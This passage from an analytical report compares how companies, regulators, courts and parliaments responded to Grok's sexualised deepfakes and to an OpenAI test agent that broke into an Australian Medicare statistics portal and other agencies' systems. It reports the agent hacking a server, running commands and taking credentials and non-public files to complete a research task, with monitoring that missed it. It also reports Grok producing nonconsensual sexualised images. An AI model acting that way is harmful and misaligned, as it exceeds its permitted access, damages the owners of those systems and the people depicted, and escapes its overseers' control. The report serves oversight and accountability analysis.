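Each sampled picture stood for about 230 others, so the estimate for children is based on only about 100 pictures. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging ages would widen that range. The group also didn't check whether the people in the pictures had consented. Its total is equivalent to about 11,000 images an hour, well above Oh's figure, though the two counts covered different days and may have used different criteria. Either figure is enough to rule out X's first explanation,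 that a few users were breaking the rules.

These counts covered only the images Grok posted publicly. Outsiders could not count the images people made privately in Grok's own app, but they could test the tool. After X announced its new restrictions, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the subjects had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The samples are too small to tell whether Grok had improved.

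The publicity got X to change its product within three weeks, faster than IBM or Microsoft did after Gender Shades. But in June an investigation found that Grok's platform still hosted explicit AI-made content, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

### Blocks, investigations and a court order

Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster than other governments, blocking Grok outright. The Philippines followed within days, and all three restored access within about three weeks, after receiving assurances from the company. Governments can block a chatbot without proving what went wrong inside xAI. But a block also cuts off everyone who used Grok harmlessly, and a government less tolerant of criticism could use the same power against a chatbot that embarrassed it.

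Ofcom was almost as quick to start. It gave X a chance to explain itself and opened the case a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay" (Roch Valley Radio). By Ofcom's last update, in mid-October, 275 days had passed and it had not issued even provisional findings. If it does, X will have a right to reply before a final decision. Ofcom could then fine the company up to the greater of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

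The case is against X, not xAI. Ofcom found on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the internet or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. Ofcom can therefore question X about spreading the pictures, but has much less power to question xAI, the developer, about why its model made them.

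Besides questioning X, Ofcom had its researchers run their own accounts on X and Grok in February and March to see what the products did, much as outside groups do in fake-account audits. It also used its legal powers to collect company records. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator unexpectedly discovered that some pornography behind X's age checks was still open to accounts that had not proved their age. This problem was unrelated to the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding.

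Other cases opened in quick succession. Two days after starting his investigation, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. The European Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, French police searched X's Paris office, and the British and Irish privacy regulators began their own inquiries. The status of these cases in December 2026 is unclear.

Offlimits, an outside group that works against online abuse, obtained the Dutch court order by suing xAI in Amsterdam and presenting evidence that people could still get round the new safeguards. The court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day that xAI disobeyed the order. This combination of outside group and court looks like the most effective one in the Grok case, because Offlimits had no power to punish xAI but could test the product and bring a case that the court would never have opened by itself.

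Elected officials mostly made new laws. In January the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to let victims sue people who make such images, but the bill still needed the House's approval. In February Britain made it a crime to create such images, and ministers promised to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The EU's ban on AI systems that make them took effect on 2 December 2026, almost a year after the pictures spread. Three American senators also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but neither company did.

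The forums that acted in the Grok case compare as follows:

| Forum | What it could see | Whose standard | Independence from xAI | What it imposed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's and X's managers | The model, the records and all requests | The company's policies | None | Limits on the tool | About three weeks |
| Outside groups and reporters | Public replies and their own tests | Their own | Full | Bad publicity | About a week |
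| Indonesia and Malaysia | Public images | National law | Full | A temporary block | Just over two weeks |
| Ofcom | Its own tests and X's records | The Online Safety Act | Full | No penalty by mid-October | Opened in under three weeks |
| Amsterdam court | Evidence from both sides | Dutch law | Full | An order with daily penalties | Three months |
| Legislatures | Press reports and officials' evidence | Whatever could win a majority | Companies can lobby them | New offences and bans | From weeks to a year |

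xAI's managers had the best view of the problem and could have prevented it before anyone else knew the feature existed. No hired auditor is known to have examined it. Voters had no direct part either, beyond having chosen the politicians who wrote the new laws.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The agent was an internal test model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It could not find the figure, so it hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It ran commands on the server and took files that were not public, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

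OpenAI's models also gained unauthorized access at three other agencies. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, for example, a model used login details it had found embedded in a public map. OpenAI says none of the agencies lost records about individual patients or crimes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaches the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
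| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff see the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal is vulnerable |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions in parliament |
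| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator |
| 23 November | Ministers release almost 100 pages of messages about the breach |

OpenAI found the Australian breach because it reviewed its records after the break-in at Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says this review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Monitoring on the day of the breach had evidently not raised an alarm that anyone acted on.

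OpenAI waited another 29 days before telling the victim. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish investigating first, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its email went to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and nobody at the agency saw it until almost 36 hours after it arrived.

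The first notice to Services Australia may also have been wrong. According to the notice, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reports that OpenAI later said the agent took login credentials. The difference matters to anyone securing a server because stolen passwords need to be changed even after the hole is closed.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why it disclosed the breach when it did. Three days before the email, Fortune (2026) noted that no American law required OpenAI to report incidents of this kind. But OpenAI was under growing pressure. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked whether it knew of similar cases, and it had refused to answer. European officials had also just confirmed receiving a report on another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. The AI Act requires developers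 of the riskiest models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. OpenAI had good reason to think that more of its agents' conduct would come out, though this may not have been its only reason for disclosing the breach.

The government was slow too. According to its own documents, the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. OpenAI had offered to brief Services Australia, but the agency didn't contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny.

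### How Australia responded

Parliament provided the fullest debate in either case. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney, apologised to a committee and answered its questions. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to attend. Kwon said that OpenAI would now monitor new models more closely in training, check its agents' tests back to November 2025 and notify victims immediately, even with partial information. He supported a legal duty to report breaches. OpenAI also promised a taskforce of local experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules before the end of 2026.

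Parliament also questioned the government. On 23 November, ministers released messages that Senator Fatima Payman had asked for, and most of what the public knows about the agency's missed email comes from them. The chain of delegation helped voters here, because the forum judging OpenAI had to account for its own delay.

The government quickly proposed new rules. Officials completed a rapid review, and ministers accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says that the planned regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. The country's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The association for Australian technology workers asked where the qualified people would come from, a question that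 also applies to the EU's small evaluation unit.

Many criminal offences require intent, but nobody told the agent to hack anything, and an executive who merely approved a research task has no such intent. One of the review's recommendations was therefore an offence of "failure to prevent", under which prosecutors would have to show that a company's model did harm and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors could then use records to establish which monitors were running, instead of having to prove what somebody at OpenAI intended.

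These are still plans, and the government intends to legislate in 2027. The recommendations ask officials to consider a reporting duty but do not create one or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). It is not clear that the breach broke any existing Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). No authority had announced a penalty by early December.

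| Forum | What it could see | Whose standard | Independence from OpenAI | What it imposed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | All the agent's records | OpenAI's policies | None | New monitoring and notification rules | Up to 55 days to find the breach |
| Services Australia | Its own server | Its security rules | Full | Repairs to its portal | Learned of it after 84 days |
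| Parliament | OpenAI's testimony and government messages | No AI-specific rule yet | Full | A public apology and explanation | 110 days to the hearing |
| Australian ministers | What OpenAI and agencies told them | Standards they are still writing | They want AI companies to invest in Australia | Public criticism and planned laws | 98 days to disclosure |

The table omits outside groups and hired auditors because none is known to have found anything. The independence of the ministers judging OpenAI is also questionable. They hoped the company would invest, which gave them a reason to go easy on it, but their own officials had failed to secure the system that was attacked, which gave them a reason to blame OpenAI for everything.

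### How long each step took

For Grok, the next table counts days from 25 December 2025, the first day in AI Forensics' sample; for the Medicare breach, it counts from 18 June 2026.

| First step of each kind | Grok | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer discovers the problem | Unknown | By day 55 |
| The public learns of it | By day 8 | Day 98 |
| The product or its testing changes | Day 15 | Announced by day 102, though changes after Hugging Face began by day 61 |
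| A government or court imposes a legal sanction | Day 16 (a block), day 91 (the Dutch order) | None by day 170 |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the government then took 14 to tell the public. If a 15-day reporting deadline had run from 12 August, the government would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A two-day deadline would have saved almost four weeks. Neither deadline would have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. Only better monitoring could do that, so an Australian law that concentrates on prompt reporting would miss the largest part of the delay.

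### Who has to notice first?

The two incidents suggest that outside audits can measure how often a harm occurs only when the harm is visible from outside. The best evidence comes from comparing public and private pictures within the Grok case, where the company, the model and the weeks were the same. Researchers produced several counts of the public pictures and none of the private ones. Reuters tested private use by making its own requests, which showed how readily Grok would undress somebody but not how often it did.

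The Medicare breach fits the claim less well because it left evidence. The agent ran commands on a government server and left a file there, and Services Australia could in principle have noticed either. Hugging Face did notice when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Outsiders apparently need a reason to look as well as something to find, and the owner of a statistics portal has few reasons to look. Researchers outside both organisations had no chance of noticing the breach, since the model was not on sale.

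A second possible lesson is that regulators depend on someone else to notice a problem first. Both cases began this way. Ofcom started with press reports about Grok, and Australia heard of its own breach from the company responsible. But once Ofcom had an open case and the power to demand records, it found the fault in X's age checks itself. Regulators may depend on others mainly because they so rarely look before there is a scandal, and Australia had no AI regulator that could have looked.

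Two cases are too few to show how far either lesson applies elsewhere. Both became public, so we can't learn from them about undiscovered incidents, on which every forum failed. The Medicare breach would be one of those if OpenAI had not searched its old records. Besides differing in visibility, one case involved a consumer product and the other an internal test. They also happened in different countries under different laws, and sexual images of children provoke people more than stolen statistics do. Any of these differences might explain why xAI changed its product in 15 days while Australia waited 98 days to hear that anything had happened.
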